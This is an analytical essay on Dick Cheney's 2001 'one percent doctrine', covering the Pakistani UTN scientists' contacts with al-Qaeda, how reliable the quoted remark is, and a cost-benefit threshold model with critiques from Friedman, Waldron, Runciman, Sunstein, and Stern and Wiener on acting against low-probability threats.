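# The One Percent Doctrine and Acting on Low-Probability Threats of Covert Capability

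## What Cheney said in 2001 and what the doctrine claims

The one percent doctrine is the rule that a government should respond to a very small chance of a catastrophic hostile capability as if the capability were certain. The name comes from a remark by US Vice President Dick Cheney at a White House briefing in late November 2001, less than three months after the September 11 attacks. American intelligence had learned that retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met the leaders of al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, and officials feared that al-Qaeda was on its way to a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind (2006) made the remark public in June 2006 in *The One Percent Doctrine*, which called it a standard of action that would shape the administration's responses for years.

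The problem is wider than terrorism. A government may suspect a rival of a covert capability, meaning a weapon, programme or AI system that the rival has or is building in secret. It must then decide how strong the evidence has to be before it acts. That level is the evidential bar, and Cheney's remark is an argument for setting it very low.

### The scientists and the campfire meeting

The Pakistani organisation was Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN). Retired nuclear scientists, military officers and engineers ran it, ostensibly as a charity for welfare projects in Afghanistan. According to the White House fact sheet *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (2001), UTN's founder, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had worked on Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme in its early days and had directed the Khushab reactor, which by 2001 produced enough plutonium for up to two bombs a year. He left Pakistan's Atomic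 Energy Commission after criticising the government for moving towards signing the nuclear test ban treaty, and he advocated supplying other Islamic nations with enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium.

George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, gives the fullest first-hand account of the affair in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). According to Tenet, many of Mahmood's former colleagues thought him something of a madman, and in 1987 he had published a book arguing that the world would soon end in a nuclear holocaust. Shortly before September 11, a friendly intelligence service picked up information that UTN's real purpose was to help al-Qaeda build chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. A CIA officer then asked Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence, about the group, and Kusa said that it had tried to sell Libya a nuclear weapon and that Libya had refused.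 Tenet found this credible, partly because the CIA already knew that Libya had another supplier, the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

The CIA passed its information to Pakistan, whose investigators brought in seven UTN board members, questioned them deferentially and let them go home every evening. All seven denied wrongdoing. In the autumn of 2001, a Western intelligence service delivered a much more specific report. Its source said that Mahmood and his associate Abdul Majeed, an expert in nuclear fuels, had met Osama bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri around a campfire in Afghanistan in August, a few weeks before the attacks. According to the source, the four men discussed how al-Qaeda should build a nuclear device. The Pakistanis confronted Mahmood and Majeed with this report and again made no progress. Tenet concluded that only the president could move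 the matter forward.

### Two versions of the remark

In Suskind's telling, Tenet briefed Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in the White House Situation Room. Cheney first said that the country faced a "low-probability, high-impact event" and had to deal with it in some way that nobody had yet defined. He then defined it, in a passage Suskind read aloud for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build or develop a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

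Tenet remembers the occasion differently. He says President Bush was also there, and that Tenet himself brought two officials: Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, his chief for weapons of mass destruction, and an analyst he calls Kevin K. Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. The analyst answered that a traditional assessment would be that it probably did not, "but I can't assure you they don't". Cheney then said that if there was a one percent chance they did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

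The two wordings differ in ways that affect the whole argument. Suskind's version concerns help with a weapon, while Tenet's concerns possession of one, a later and far more dangerous stage. The difference between "pursue" and "treat" matters more. An investigator can pursue a lead as if it were true by assigning every available officer to it, without concluding anything about who is guilty. Treating a suspicion as a certainty in the response could extend to bombing someone. In neither account had anybody estimated the probability at one percent. Cheney seems to have used the figure for a chance that the analysts considered small but could not rule out.

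It is unclear how far the quotation can be trusted, because Suskind was not present and named no source for the scene. He told Democracy Now! that more than a hundred people had helped with *The One Percent Doctrine*, and he discouraged the idea that Tenet was the main one. In the same interview he gave a looser version, in which the one percent chance was that someone had given terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Tenet was there, but he wrote his account more than five years later, after Suskind's book had come out, and his recollection of his own most famous phrase had changed over time. He had reportedly told Bush that the case on Iraqi weapons was a "slam dunk". According to *Columbia Journalism Review*, he questioned the "slam dunk" quotation in 2004, admitted to it in 2005, had no memory of it according to Suskind's 2006 book, and in his memoir applied it only to the public presentation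 of the case.

In his memoir, Tenet confirms and defends Cheney's remark, though he had little motive to shield him. The Fox News article *Rice Suggests Former CIA Director's 'Slam Dunk' Comment Was Clear Idea* described the memoir as very critical of Cheney. Tenet did have a stake in defending the remark, since he carried out the mission that followed.

It is unclear whether Cheney ever confirmed or disputed the words. In the White House's *Interview of the Vice President by John King, CNN* (2006), given within days of the book's first excerpts, neither man mentioned the remark. That September, in the White House's *Interview of the Vice President by Tim Russert, NBC News* (2006), Cheney described the fear behind it, that an al-Qaeda cell in an American city with a nuclear or biological weapon could cause a death toll rivaling that of all the country's wars. This, he said, "drove our thinking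 in the aftermath of 9/11". His account fits both versions of the remark, so it doesn't establish the wording. It is fairly safe to say that Cheney used the one percent figure about al-Qaeda and nuclear weapons, but less safe to rely on his exact words.

### What the United States did, and what investigators found

Bush sent Tenet to Islamabad the next day. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, objected that the Americans were talking about men hiding in caves, and that his own experts thought such men were far from able to build a bomb. Tenet knew that A. Q. Khan was one of those experts. He replied that a few determined men with money could now build a device if they obtained the material. He asked Musharraf to investigate UTN more vigorously, take a full inventory of Pakistan's nuclear material, and look closely at certain people in the army and the intelligence service, and Musharraf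 agreed.

Pakistani investigators questioned the UTN leaders again, this time with American experts and polygraphs, and obtained confessions. Mahmood confirmed the August meeting and produced a rough, hand-drawn bomb design that he had shown to al-Qaeda's leaders. He said he had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. Bin Laden answered, "What if we already have the material?" Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical. An unidentified al-Qaeda leader had also shown the visitors a canister that may have contained something radioactive.

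On 20 December 2001 Bush announced sanctions that froze any assets UTN and three of its directors, including Mahmood and Majeed, held within American jurisdiction (White House, *President Blocks More Assets in Financial War On Terrorism*, 2001). He warned that anyone who did business with them would not do business with the United States. The accompanying White House fact sheet was more definite about the nuclear material than Tenet's later account. It stated that an associate of bin Laden had indicated that he had nuclear material and wanted to know how to make a weapon from it, and that searchers had found documents on the basic physics of nuclear weapons at UTN's premises in Kabul.

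Investigators spent several more months on the leads. Tenet concludes that the United States and its partners appear to have disrupted UTN in the early stages of its dealings with al-Qaeda. He describes the work as trying to prove a negative as well as anyone can, and he admits that nobody knows how many similar groups exist. Nothing he reports contradicts the analyst's first judgement that al-Qaeda probably had no weapon. But the suspicions of contact and intent turned out to be right, and the scientists' social standing had nearly protected them from serious questioning.

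In the case that gave the doctrine its name, the United States succeeded without attacking Pakistan or seizing its arsenal. It pressed a partner government, questioned suspects and froze bank accounts. These steps would have been sensible even at a probability well short of certainty. The case supports taking remote threats seriously, but because nobody used force, it offers almost no evidence on whether a government should do so on a one percent suspicion.

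### Three claims in one remark

Cheney's remark contains three separate claims, and a person can accept one without the others, so people who argue about the doctrine are often disputing different claims.

The doctrine's mildest claim is that low-probability catastrophes deserve attention. Before September 11, Tenet writes, the consensus inside and outside the government was that "guys in caves can't get WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). Even the people he put in charge of a new unit on the subject hoped only to prove a negative. When officials treat a small chance as no chance, nobody investigates, so nobody learns whether the chance was small. Few critics of the doctrine would reject this claim.

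A second claim is that the response need not wait for proof. Most American civil trials use the "preponderance of evidence" standard, which requires the claimant to show that a fact is more likely than not. In Suskind's version, Cheney rejected even that as a condition for acting. The general principle is sound, since people evacuate buildings for alarms that are usually false. Whether it holds in a given case depends on the harm and expense of acting and on how bad the threat would be, and a standard calculation gives the break-even probability. In the same weeks, Tenet's staff were receiving unsubstantiated rumours that someone had smuggled a small nuclear device into the country, bound for New York. The Department of Energy quietly sent radiation detectors to the city, a step that almost any probability above zero would justify.

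The third claim, and the distinctive one, is that a one percent chance calls for the same response as certainty, as presumably does any probability in between. Ordinarily a government's response depends on how likely it is that the suspected capability is real. It might collect more intelligence at one percent, demand inspections at twenty, and consider force only when it is nearly sure. Under the third claim, evidence that raises the probability from one percent to sixty doesn't change what the government does. Only evidence that lowers it below one percent would justify calling off the response, so in practice the suspect has to prove that it lacks the capability. Such evidence is very hard to come by. The analyst at the briefing thought al-Qaeda probably had no weapon but still could not give the assurance.

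The third claim has some merit as a corrective. If a bureaucracy habitually rounds one percent down to zero, a leader may do some good by ordering it to round up, at least when the result is an investigation. Tenet defends the remark in roughly this way, arguing that conventional risk assessment no longer applied to terrorists with such weapons and that the government had to rule out any possibility of their succeeding. Taken literally, though, the rule fails when the response carries a catastrophic risk of its own. Suppose that heavy pressure on Musharraf had carried a one percent chance of bringing down his government and leaving Pakistan's bombs in unknown hands. Under the rule, the United States would have to treat that outcome as certain too, and so hold back. The rule would then require both applying the pressure and holding back, and choosing between them would mean comparing probabilities,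 which the rule does not allow.

Suskind thought Cheney meant all three, and meant them to apply to far more than one case. He told The American Prospect that the rule set "mere suspicion" as the standard for using American power, and he told Democracy Now! that it let the country operate in "an evidence-free realm". Tenet rejects this reading and is convinced that Cheney did not want officials to ignore contrary evidence or apply the rule to every threat.

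One episode in Tenet's memoir counts against the sweeping version, because suspicion was not enough for an arrest. Two associates of bin Laden, a physicist and an agronomist, were living in Sudan. Both had American degrees and businesses that could have served as fronts for weapons work. FBI agents interviewed them and reported strong suspicions but insufficient grounds for extradition. In mid-2002, half a year after the briefing, the CIA sent Mowatt-Larssen to persuade them to change sides, and they refused. It is also uncertain how much American policy followed Cheney's thinking. In *'By no means the malevolent force he was painted out to be'*, the Miller Center, which collected oral histories of the Bush presidency, describes the exact extent of his influence as still contested. There is good evidence that Cheney made the remark, but the claim that it became a standing policy is Suskind's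 interpretation and is disputed.

### The public statements of 2002

No official document adopted a one percent rule, and the closest official statements came in 2002. In June, Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long. In September, his administration published its National Security Strategy, which sets out the president's aims for American security policy. Its best-known passage states that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, and the stronger the case for anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

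This sounds like Cheney, and it shares his second claim. But the Strategy tells leaders to accept uncertainty about when and where an enemy will strike, while Cheney was talking about uncertainty over whether the capability existed. The Strategy also says that the case for action strengthens as the threat grows, and that the United States will not use force in every case. This leaves room for probability to affect the decision, which the third claim does not allow.

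Bush's speech on Iraq of 7 October 2002 is further still from the doctrine, although its most famous line is often quoted alongside it. In the clip carried by Michigan Public (2007), Bush says that the country faces "clear evidence of peril" and must not hold off until it has conclusive proof, because that proof might be a mushroom cloud. He was asking the public to act on strong evidence that fell short of proof, not on a remote chance. In the same broadcast, Tenet said the intelligence indicated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and was not expected to have a weapon before 2007 to 2009. A leader who openly invoked the one percent doctrine would not have needed to claim clear evidence. Leaders who make that claim can be held to it later, as the administration was after the invasion of Iraq.

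### Prevention, intention and the two kinds of error

The Strategy spoke of acting "preemptively", which means attacking first because an enemy attack is believed to be imminent. Preventive action, by contrast, is meant to stop a capability that may become dangerous later. Intelligence on an imminent attack can usually draw on traces such as troops moving up or missiles being fuelled, while the case for preventive action depends on a forecast of what someone will be able to do, and want to do, in some years' time. Bush administration officials tended to use "preemption" to cover prevention as well. Rice did so openly in the television interview that Fox News reported when Tenet's memoir came out. She defined imminence by whether a country was in a stronger position to deal with a threat today than it would be tomorrow, which would make any rival that is growing stronger an imminent threat.

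An actor can also have the intention to attack without the capability, or the capability without the intention. In 2001 al-Qaeda had the intention beyond reasonable doubt, since bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty, but its capability was uncertain. Pakistan had a working arsenal but no wish to use it on the United States. An attack requires both, so the probabilities multiply. To use hypothetical numbers, if there is a one percent chance that a state has a secret weapon and a one in ten chance that it would use the weapon if it had one, the chance of an attack is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Cheney could ignore the second factor for al-Qaeda because it was close to one, but it has to be included when his rule is applied to a government that wants to survive.

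"Capability" can mean much less than having a weapon. In the 2006 White House transcript, Russert asked Cheney whether he would have invaded Iraq if the CIA had told him that Iraq had no such weapons. Cheney answered that inspectors had found no stockpiles, but that Saddam Hussein had kept the capability and would have resumed once sanctions ended. If know-how and a past record are enough, many countries have a threatening capability.

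A government that acts on uncertain evidence can make a false accusation (a false positive), treating a state as a violator when it is not one, or miss a violation (a false negative), failing to act against a state that is cheating. For the same evidence, requiring less proof reduces missed violations but increases false accusations. Pakistan's first, polite questioning of Mahmood came close to a missed violation. In the same months, a captured al-Qaeda trainer created the risk of a false accusation when he told Egyptian interrogators that the group had worked with Russian criminals to bring canisters of nuclear material into New York, a claim he later retracted. The lesson Tenet and his colleagues took from September 11, that "we could not afford to be surprised", concerns only missed violations. Wrongly freezing a small charity's accounts would have been a minor mistake, but wrongly attacking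 a state would have been a serious one, and Cheney did not say in either version of his remark what he would give up to avoid it.

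## How likely a threat must be before acting on it is worthwhile

Whether a one percent chance is enough to act on depends on the action. Sending radiation detectors to New York and invading a country are both responses to a suspected bomb, but they need very different odds to be worthwhile. Risk analysts find those odds by comparing the expected cost of a response with that of doing nothing. An expected cost is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. The action threshold, or p*, is the probability of a real threat above which the response has the lower expected cost.

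### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody responds. A response averts a share e of that loss, where e is between 0 and 1. Responding also causes losses of its own, C if the threat is real and F if it is false. L, C and F must all be in the same unit, such as lives, dollars or a rough judgement of overall harm. C and F can differ a good deal, because C includes any retaliation by a guilty party, while F includes the consequences of wronging an innocent one.

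A government that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. If it responds and the threat is real, it pays C and still suffers the part of the loss that it failed to avert, (1 − e)L. If it responds and the threat is false, it pays F. Its expected loss is then:

p[(1 − e)L + C] + (1 − p)F

Responding is the better choice when this is smaller than pL, which simplifies to:

p(eL − C) > (1 − p)F

On the left is the net benefit of a correct response, weighted by the chance that the response is correct. On the right is the cost of a mistaken response, weighted by the chance of a mistake. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

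p* = F / (F + eL − C)

Hypothetical numbers illustrate how the threshold changes. In the starting case, an unanswered threat causes a loss of 1,000, responding prevents half of that loss, and the response itself causes a loss of 20 whether or not the threat is real.

| Case | L | e | C | F | Net benefit if real (eL − C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 480 | 4% |
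| Costlier mistake | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 480 | about 17% |
| Less effective response | 1,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Larger catastrophe | 10,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 4,980 | 0.4% |

The effectiveness of the response, e, matters as much as the size of the catastrophe, L, because the two enter the formula only as a product. Arguments about remote threats tend to focus on L, but even when the catastrophe would be terrible, a less effective response needs a more likely threat to justify it. If C is larger than eL, no probability is high enough, because the response does more harm than good even when the threat is certainly real.

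The threshold is as low as 1% only if the net benefit of a correct response is at least 99 times the harm of a mistaken one. In the starting case it is 24 times, and even a response that averted the whole loss would raise it only to 49 times, for a threshold of 2%. The questioning and asset freezes of 2001 surely had a ratio far above 99, since they did little harm and the feared loss was a city. For such steps, Cheney's one percent was, if anything, too high a threshold. An invasion would almost never reach a ratio of 99.

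When p is only the chance that a state has a weapon, L must also be multiplied by the chance that the state would use it. If that chance is one in ten, L falls from 1,000 in the starting case to 100, the net benefit of a correct response falls from 480 to 30, and the threshold rises from 4% to 40%.

### What changes when p becomes 1

A leader with a 1% threshold still estimates p and compares it with that threshold, but one who treats a 1% threat as certain sets p to 1. The condition for acting then becomes eL > C. The harm from a mistake, F, drops out because a certain threat cannot be a false alarm. In the starting case, a leader who treats the threat as certain would act because 500 exceeds 20, even if F were 100,000.

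In *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), Benjamin Friedman, then a doctoral candidate in political science at MIT, used insurance to explain the difference between treating a threat as unlikely and treating it as certain. Someone who faces a 1% chance of losing $10,000 should pay no more than $100 to prevent the loss, while someone who treats the loss as certain will pay almost $10,000. Friedman accepted that a small chance of catastrophe can justify expensive defences, but he objected to pretending that the catastrophe was certain, which he thought made the Iraq war and a $600 billion defence budget seem sensible.

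Treating the threat as certain also distorts the choice between responses. Suppose the response in the starting case is sanctions and inspections, and the alternative is a war. The war averts 90% of the loss, but it causes harm of 100 if the threat is real and 300 if it is not. It is better than doing nothing only if the probability of the threat is above about 27%, and better than sanctions only above about 47%. At 1%, both responses do more harm than good, with an expected net harm of 15 for sanctions and 289 for war. A leader who treats the threat as certain considers only the net benefits if it is real, which are 480 for sanctions and 800 for war, and so chooses war.

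In an April 2008 review for the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron guessed that people who sincerely believed Iraq might have banned weapons would have put the chance at about one in three or one in five. With the made-up numbers above, war is better than doing nothing but worse than sanctions if the chance is one in three, and worse than doing nothing if it is one in five. A government that estimates p at least has to notice such differences.

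Waldron's most troubling example of what the doctrine permits is torture. Many opponents of torture make an exception for the ticking bomb, where interrogators know that a prisoner can reveal the location of a nuclear device in time to disarm it. Interrogators would hardly ever know this, but under Cheney's rule they would not need to, because a small chance that the bomb exists and that the prisoner knows about it would count as certainty. Waldron concludes that the doctrine justifies torture, though strictly it does so only for people who would already permit torture in the certain case. Waldron says this is one reason some people refuse to engage with the hypothetical. A defender might limit the doctrine to investigation, excluding punishment and war, but this would protect suspects less than it seems to because investigation includes interrogation.

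### Fifty remote threats

Officials with access to intelligence face many remote threats. Suppose a government receives fifty reports in a year, each with an independent 1% chance of being real. The chance that all fifty are false is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one is real. A government that ignores every such report is taking a serious gamble, and people who have read these reports every morning are right to find that frightening.

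Treating all fifty reports as certain is still a poor solution. They include an average of 0.5 real threats a year, and in about nine years out of ten, 49 or 50 of the responses would hit innocent targets. With the starting numbers, ignoring all the reports leads to an average loss of 500 a year. Responding to all of them leads to a loss of 1,250, with 1,000 from the responses and 250 from damage they fail to prevent. If the loss from each response against an innocent target is 100 instead of 20, the total rises to 5,210.

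The result reverses when the response costs little. If investigating a report costs 1 and averts a fifth of the loss, because some plots collapse once investigators ask questions, then fifty inquiries cost 50 and save an average of 100. So the 40% figure supports investigating unlikely threats, but not attacking because of them. The figure also assumes that the reports are independent. If all fifty came from one informant and were true or false together, the chance that any was real would be 1%.

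A government with fifty reports must also decide which to deal with first, and it can't rank them if it has ruled out comparing probabilities. Waldron retells an episode from Suskind's book in which American officials suspected al-Qaeda of hiding attack plans in the pixels of digital photographs. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, and the public threat level went up. The suspicion turned out to have little basis. Waldron compares the security agencies to the mathematician John Nash, who during his illness saw coded threats everywhere and had "no way of ordering priorities". A large response to one suspicion can also use up the resources needed to respond to others. Waldron says the occupation of Iraq left the United States unable to use armed force in support of the doctrine anywhere else.

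### When nobody knows the probability

The argument so far assumes that somebody can estimate p. Nobody at the November 2001 briefing had done so, and a defender of a low bar can fairly object that the formula is of little use without its main input. But analysts usually know something about p. If they can say only that it lies between 0.1% and 10%, a response with a threshold below 0.1% is worthwhile, one with a threshold above 10% is not, and those in between are hard to judge.

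For those cases, the best-developed defence of acting early comes from environmental policy. In its basic form, the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof, requiring a company to show that its product is safe rather than a regulator to show that it is dangerous. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) argued that the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy applied the same principle to terrorists and hostile states. They compared Bush's West Point warning with a remark made the same year by Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, that anyone who smells smoke does not wait until the house is burning down.

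The two camps were mostly hostile to each other's precautions. Bush cited incomplete science as a reason to reject the Kyoto Protocol on global warming, and the official in charge of his regulatory policy called the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". Germany's Green foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, asked for definite findings before any attack on Iraq. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, complained that Cheney's rule covered only military, security and terrorist catastrophes and had produced no such response to climate change. This selectivity doesn't prove the principle wrong, but it suggests that something else decides which threats qualify. Friedman thinks it is usually a prior political preference.

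Even so, one serious argument for the principle is that some errors are irreversible. A government that has wrongly imposed sanctions can lift them, apologise and pay compensation, but nobody can undo a nuclear explosion in a city. When only one of two possible mistakes is permanent, it is reasonable to prefer risking the other, even without an estimate of how likely the threat is. This argument is strong for sanctions and inspections but weak for war, because the deaths war causes are also permanent.

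Waiting for proof can also be dangerous, because the first conclusive evidence of a secret weapon may be its use, or a test after which the owner is too dangerous to attack. Stern and Wiener quote the political scientist Peter Feaver, who counted eleven times when a weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than the intelligence community had thought, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003. The list is a good reason to distrust reassuring estimates, but every country on it had a programme, so it doesn't show how often countries without one are suspected. Past failures can also push later estimates too high, which Lord Butler's official British inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq called a well-known phenomenon in intelligence agencies.

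One practical argument for shifting the burden of proof to the suspect is that the suspect usually knows the truth and the accuser does not. Stern and Wiener accept that this can be a sensible way to draw out information, but they also describe how little Saddam Hussein could have done to meet the burden before the 2003 invasion. If he had handed over some weapons, the United States would have suspected him of hiding more, and it treated his denials as stonewalling. American intelligence agencies were not persuaded when international inspectors found nothing. Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, later said that for the Bush administration "unaccounted for" had equalled "existing". Unless the accuser states beforehand what evidence would be enough, shifting the burden comes close to presuming the suspect guilty whatever the evidence.

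### Blair's balance of risk

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, relied on several of these arguments when he defended the Iraq war in his Sedgefield constituency on 5 March 2004. By then, searchers had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In *This may be the law, but should it be?*, Blair (2004) conceded that his opponents' judgement was "entirely rational and arguable". He accepted that Saddam might have changed his ambitions, or developed the weapons and never used them, and that terrorists might never have got hold of any. He then asked, "But do we want to take the risk?" He argued that the threat from Iraq predated September 11, but that the attacks had altered the "balance of risk" because they revealed enemies who would have rejoiced in killing 300,000 people instead of 3,000.

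In terms of the formula, Blair was arguing that September 11 had raised L, and perhaps the chance that someone would use a weapon once it existed. That is a legitimate argument for a lower threshold. But his concessions all reduce the expected loss, and he did not say by how much.

The political theorist David Runciman (2004) criticized Blair's speech a few weeks later in *The Precautionary Principle*. He read it as a version of that principle, which he summed up as better "sorry but safe". On this reading, Blair's opponents might have been right about Saddam, but the consequences would have been much worse if they were wrong than if he was. This argument compares the harm from wrongly waiting, eL − C, with the harm from wrongly acting, F, and leaves out probability.

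Leaving probability out has the same effect as assuming even odds. When p is 50%, the weights on the two sides of the formula are equal and cancel, leaving eL − C > F. Blair's argument is therefore milder than Cheney's, which puts p at 100%, but it still treats a threat that might be remote as if it were as likely as not. In the case of the more harmful mistake, the loss is 480 from wrongly waiting and 100 from wrongly acting, so a leader who compares only these losses will act, even though acting is worthwhile only if the threat is at least 17% likely.

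Blair gave an example where the reasoning works. During the war he received a specific warning of a major attack on Heathrow airport, and the government increased the police presence there. A year later he still did not know whether the police had foiled a plot or the intelligence had been wrong. "Would you prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong?" he asked. Most people would say yes to extra police at an airport, because F is small, but F is much larger for an invasion because it includes everyone who dies in a needless war.

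He also asked how forgiving the public would be if the government ignored a warning that turned out to be right. A leader who thinks like this counts the risk to his own career as part of L, which lowers the threshold without making anybody safer. Runciman was not sure that this political fear was justified. Americans had rallied round their leaders after September 11, and Spanish voters seemed to object most to the rush to judgement that followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004.

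Runciman's main complaint was that the principle can support any conclusion. Blair said "this is not a time to err on the side of caution" in a speech that argued throughout for taking precautions. The case for war that Runciman found more respectable does not depend on knowing how likely the threat was. Nobody could say whether al-Qaeda was likelier to get a bomb from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan, but it was fairly clear that war with Iraq carried fewer risks than war with either of the others, and fewer in 2003 than it would five or ten years later. In private, Blair reportedly answered the question "why Saddam?" with "Because we can", which suggests that he saw this.

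This argument is better, but it supports attacking the target that is easiest to attack, which need not be the one most likely to be dangerous. Runciman also thought that Blair could not use it in public, because he would have had to show that his government had weighed the worst cases of the invasion itself. Runciman saw too little evidence of long-term planning for that.

### Where Sunstein accepts precaution

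The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle, but he keeps part of it. In *Laws of Fear*, he rejects the general version because there are risks on all sides of a decision, and precautions create their own. Strict rules on genetically modified crops, for instance, might prevent ecological damage but leave people hungry who could have eaten the crops. Friedman concludes from this argument that the principle, taken literally, forbids both acting and not acting. Cheney's rule leads to the same contradiction in the hypothetical case where American pressure causes Pakistan's government to collapse.

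Instead of the general principle, Sunstein proposes weighing costs and benefits carefully, with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* defends precautions against the worst case and includes terrorism among its applications. Sunstein argues that people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. A government can correct these errors and keep using the formula. His more fundamental argument rests on the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot.

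Maximin, a well-known rule for decisions under uncertainty, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the starting case, the worst outcome of doing nothing is a loss of 1,000. The worst outcome of responding is a loss of 520, which is the cost of 20 plus the 500 that the response fails to avert. Maximin therefore favours responding, even if the probability of the threat is one in a billion. This is probably the closest that decision theory comes to justifying the one percent doctrine.

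But what maximin recommends depends on which outcomes are listed. If a mistaken attack could set off a wider war that costs 2,000, attacking has the worst possible outcome, and maximin rules it out, again at any probability. Sunstein warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that eliminating the worst-case scenario sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. His principle is therefore a good argument for precautions that cannot themselves end in catastrophe, such as tighter security for nuclear material. Even Friedman, who considers nuclear terrorism a remote danger, thinks the United States should probably spend more on such security.

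Anyone who believes that a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention also has to count the chance that the response causes one. A leader who can put rough numbers on the outcomes can include that chance in F. Suppose a false accusation has a 1% chance of setting off a war whose harm is rated at 10,000. That adds 100 to F, raising it from 20 to 120, and the threshold in the starting case rises from 4% to 20%.

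A defender may reply that some losses are so large that no harm done in preventing them could outweigh them. If L can grow without limit, p* falls towards zero, and the mere possibility of a threat is enough to justify acting. Runciman grants that this might make sense for an asteroid ten miles wide, but denies that terrorism is in the same category. A large terrorist attack would disrupt a country's way of life terribly, but so can the effort to prevent one, and people can compare the two.

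### Counting all the risks of a response

Stern and Wiener give the fullest account of what such a comparison would involve. They begin on Cheney's side. If an attack with weapons of mass destruction has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, which no government should ignore just because an attack is unlikely. They would also add a "catastrophe premium", since people seem to mind deaths in a single disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths. But this figure is pL, the expected loss from doing nothing, and it does not show that any particular policy would reduce that loss.

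To judge a policy, they consider what they call the full portfolio of risks. They compare the reduction in the target risk and any side benefits with the costs and the countervailing risks, which are new dangers the policy creates. Even a real threat may therefore not justify a response, because the response may do more harm than the threat would, and an uncertain threat may still be worth answering. Much of the public argument over Iraq was about whether the weapons existed, as if that alone would decide whether the war had been right.

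They apply the method to Iraq. The side benefits they consider include the end of a murderous dictatorship and Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes, although other observers credited that decision to a deal Libya had been seeking for years. The countervailing risks they list include civilian deaths, new recruits for al-Qaeda and an army too busy to deal with Iran or North Korea. They also expected a false alarm over Iraq to make other countries less willing to believe a later American warning that might be true. They cite a UN panel that warned against letting single states wage preventive war without the Security Council's approval, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

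One of their points affects C more than F. An invasion might scatter the weapons and expertise it was meant to destroy, or lead a desperate government to use them or give them away. This danger is greatest when the accusation is true. Suppose that attacking a state that really has the weapon has a 50% chance of provoking its use, causing a loss of 1,000. In the starting case this adds 500 to C, which becomes 520. Since eL is only 500, the attack is not worth making even if the threat is certain. Stern and Wiener found this sharply ironic in Iraq's case, because the leaders who were surest about the weapons had the most reason to fear this outcome.

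Governments and their advisers are also bad at predicting what wars cost. Before the invasion of Iraq, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that war would cost the United States between about $100 billion and about $1.9 trillion over a decade, without counting casualties. Davis and colleagues forecast $125 billion in expenses and 35,000 deaths over about thirty years. Wallsten and Kosec later counted $268 billion and 32,000 deaths within the first two to three years. Errors this large matter far more than whether the threshold for acting is one percent or five. If disarming a real threat had been worth a net $5 trillion, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the threshold would have been about 2% if a mistaken war cost Nordhaus's low figure and about 28% if it cost his high one.

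Stern and Wiener write that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons might have justified the war if the costs and countervailing risks had looked small, and they do not claim that it was indefensible on what people knew in early 2003. They doubt that anyone in government carefully weighed the threat against those costs and risks, and think that doing so could well have led to a decision against the war. They admit that they had the benefit of hindsight, but Nordhaus's high estimate was available before the invasion.

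Stern and Wiener expected advocates of preventive war to object that weighing its costs and benefits beforehand means "paralysis by analysis". They replied that officials can study likely scenarios in advance and update them quickly, analysing more when an error would be costly and less when time is short. The American and British governments had time for this before invading Iraq, since they spent months on diplomacy. Stern and Wiener also proposed that a White House office review counterterrorism measures, as one already did for environmental rules. Such analysis seems right for an invasion, but it would help less with a warning about Heathrow that arrives overnight. Some supporters of preventive war also accept the need to weigh costs and benefits. Stern and Wiener cite John Yoo, a former official in Bush's Justice Department, who proposed that the legal right of self-defence should itself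 depend on the probability and size of an attack, the effectiveness of the response, and its cost. His proposal would permit wars long before an attack is imminent, but it does not support treating a one percent chance as a certainty.

### Whose losses count

The formula adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. Waldron thinks this is a general weakness of Sunstein's approach. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) stresses that we need to know what we will lose from precautions as well as from inaction, but Waldron complains that he gives too little attention to who "we" are. In defending the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein counted only the costs and benefits to Americans. He acknowledged that this might be morally inappropriate when one country is harming another, but Waldron found his treatment of the problem perfunctory. Measuring losses by what people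 would pay to avoid them makes the problem worse, because poor people can pay less, so their lives seem to be worth less.

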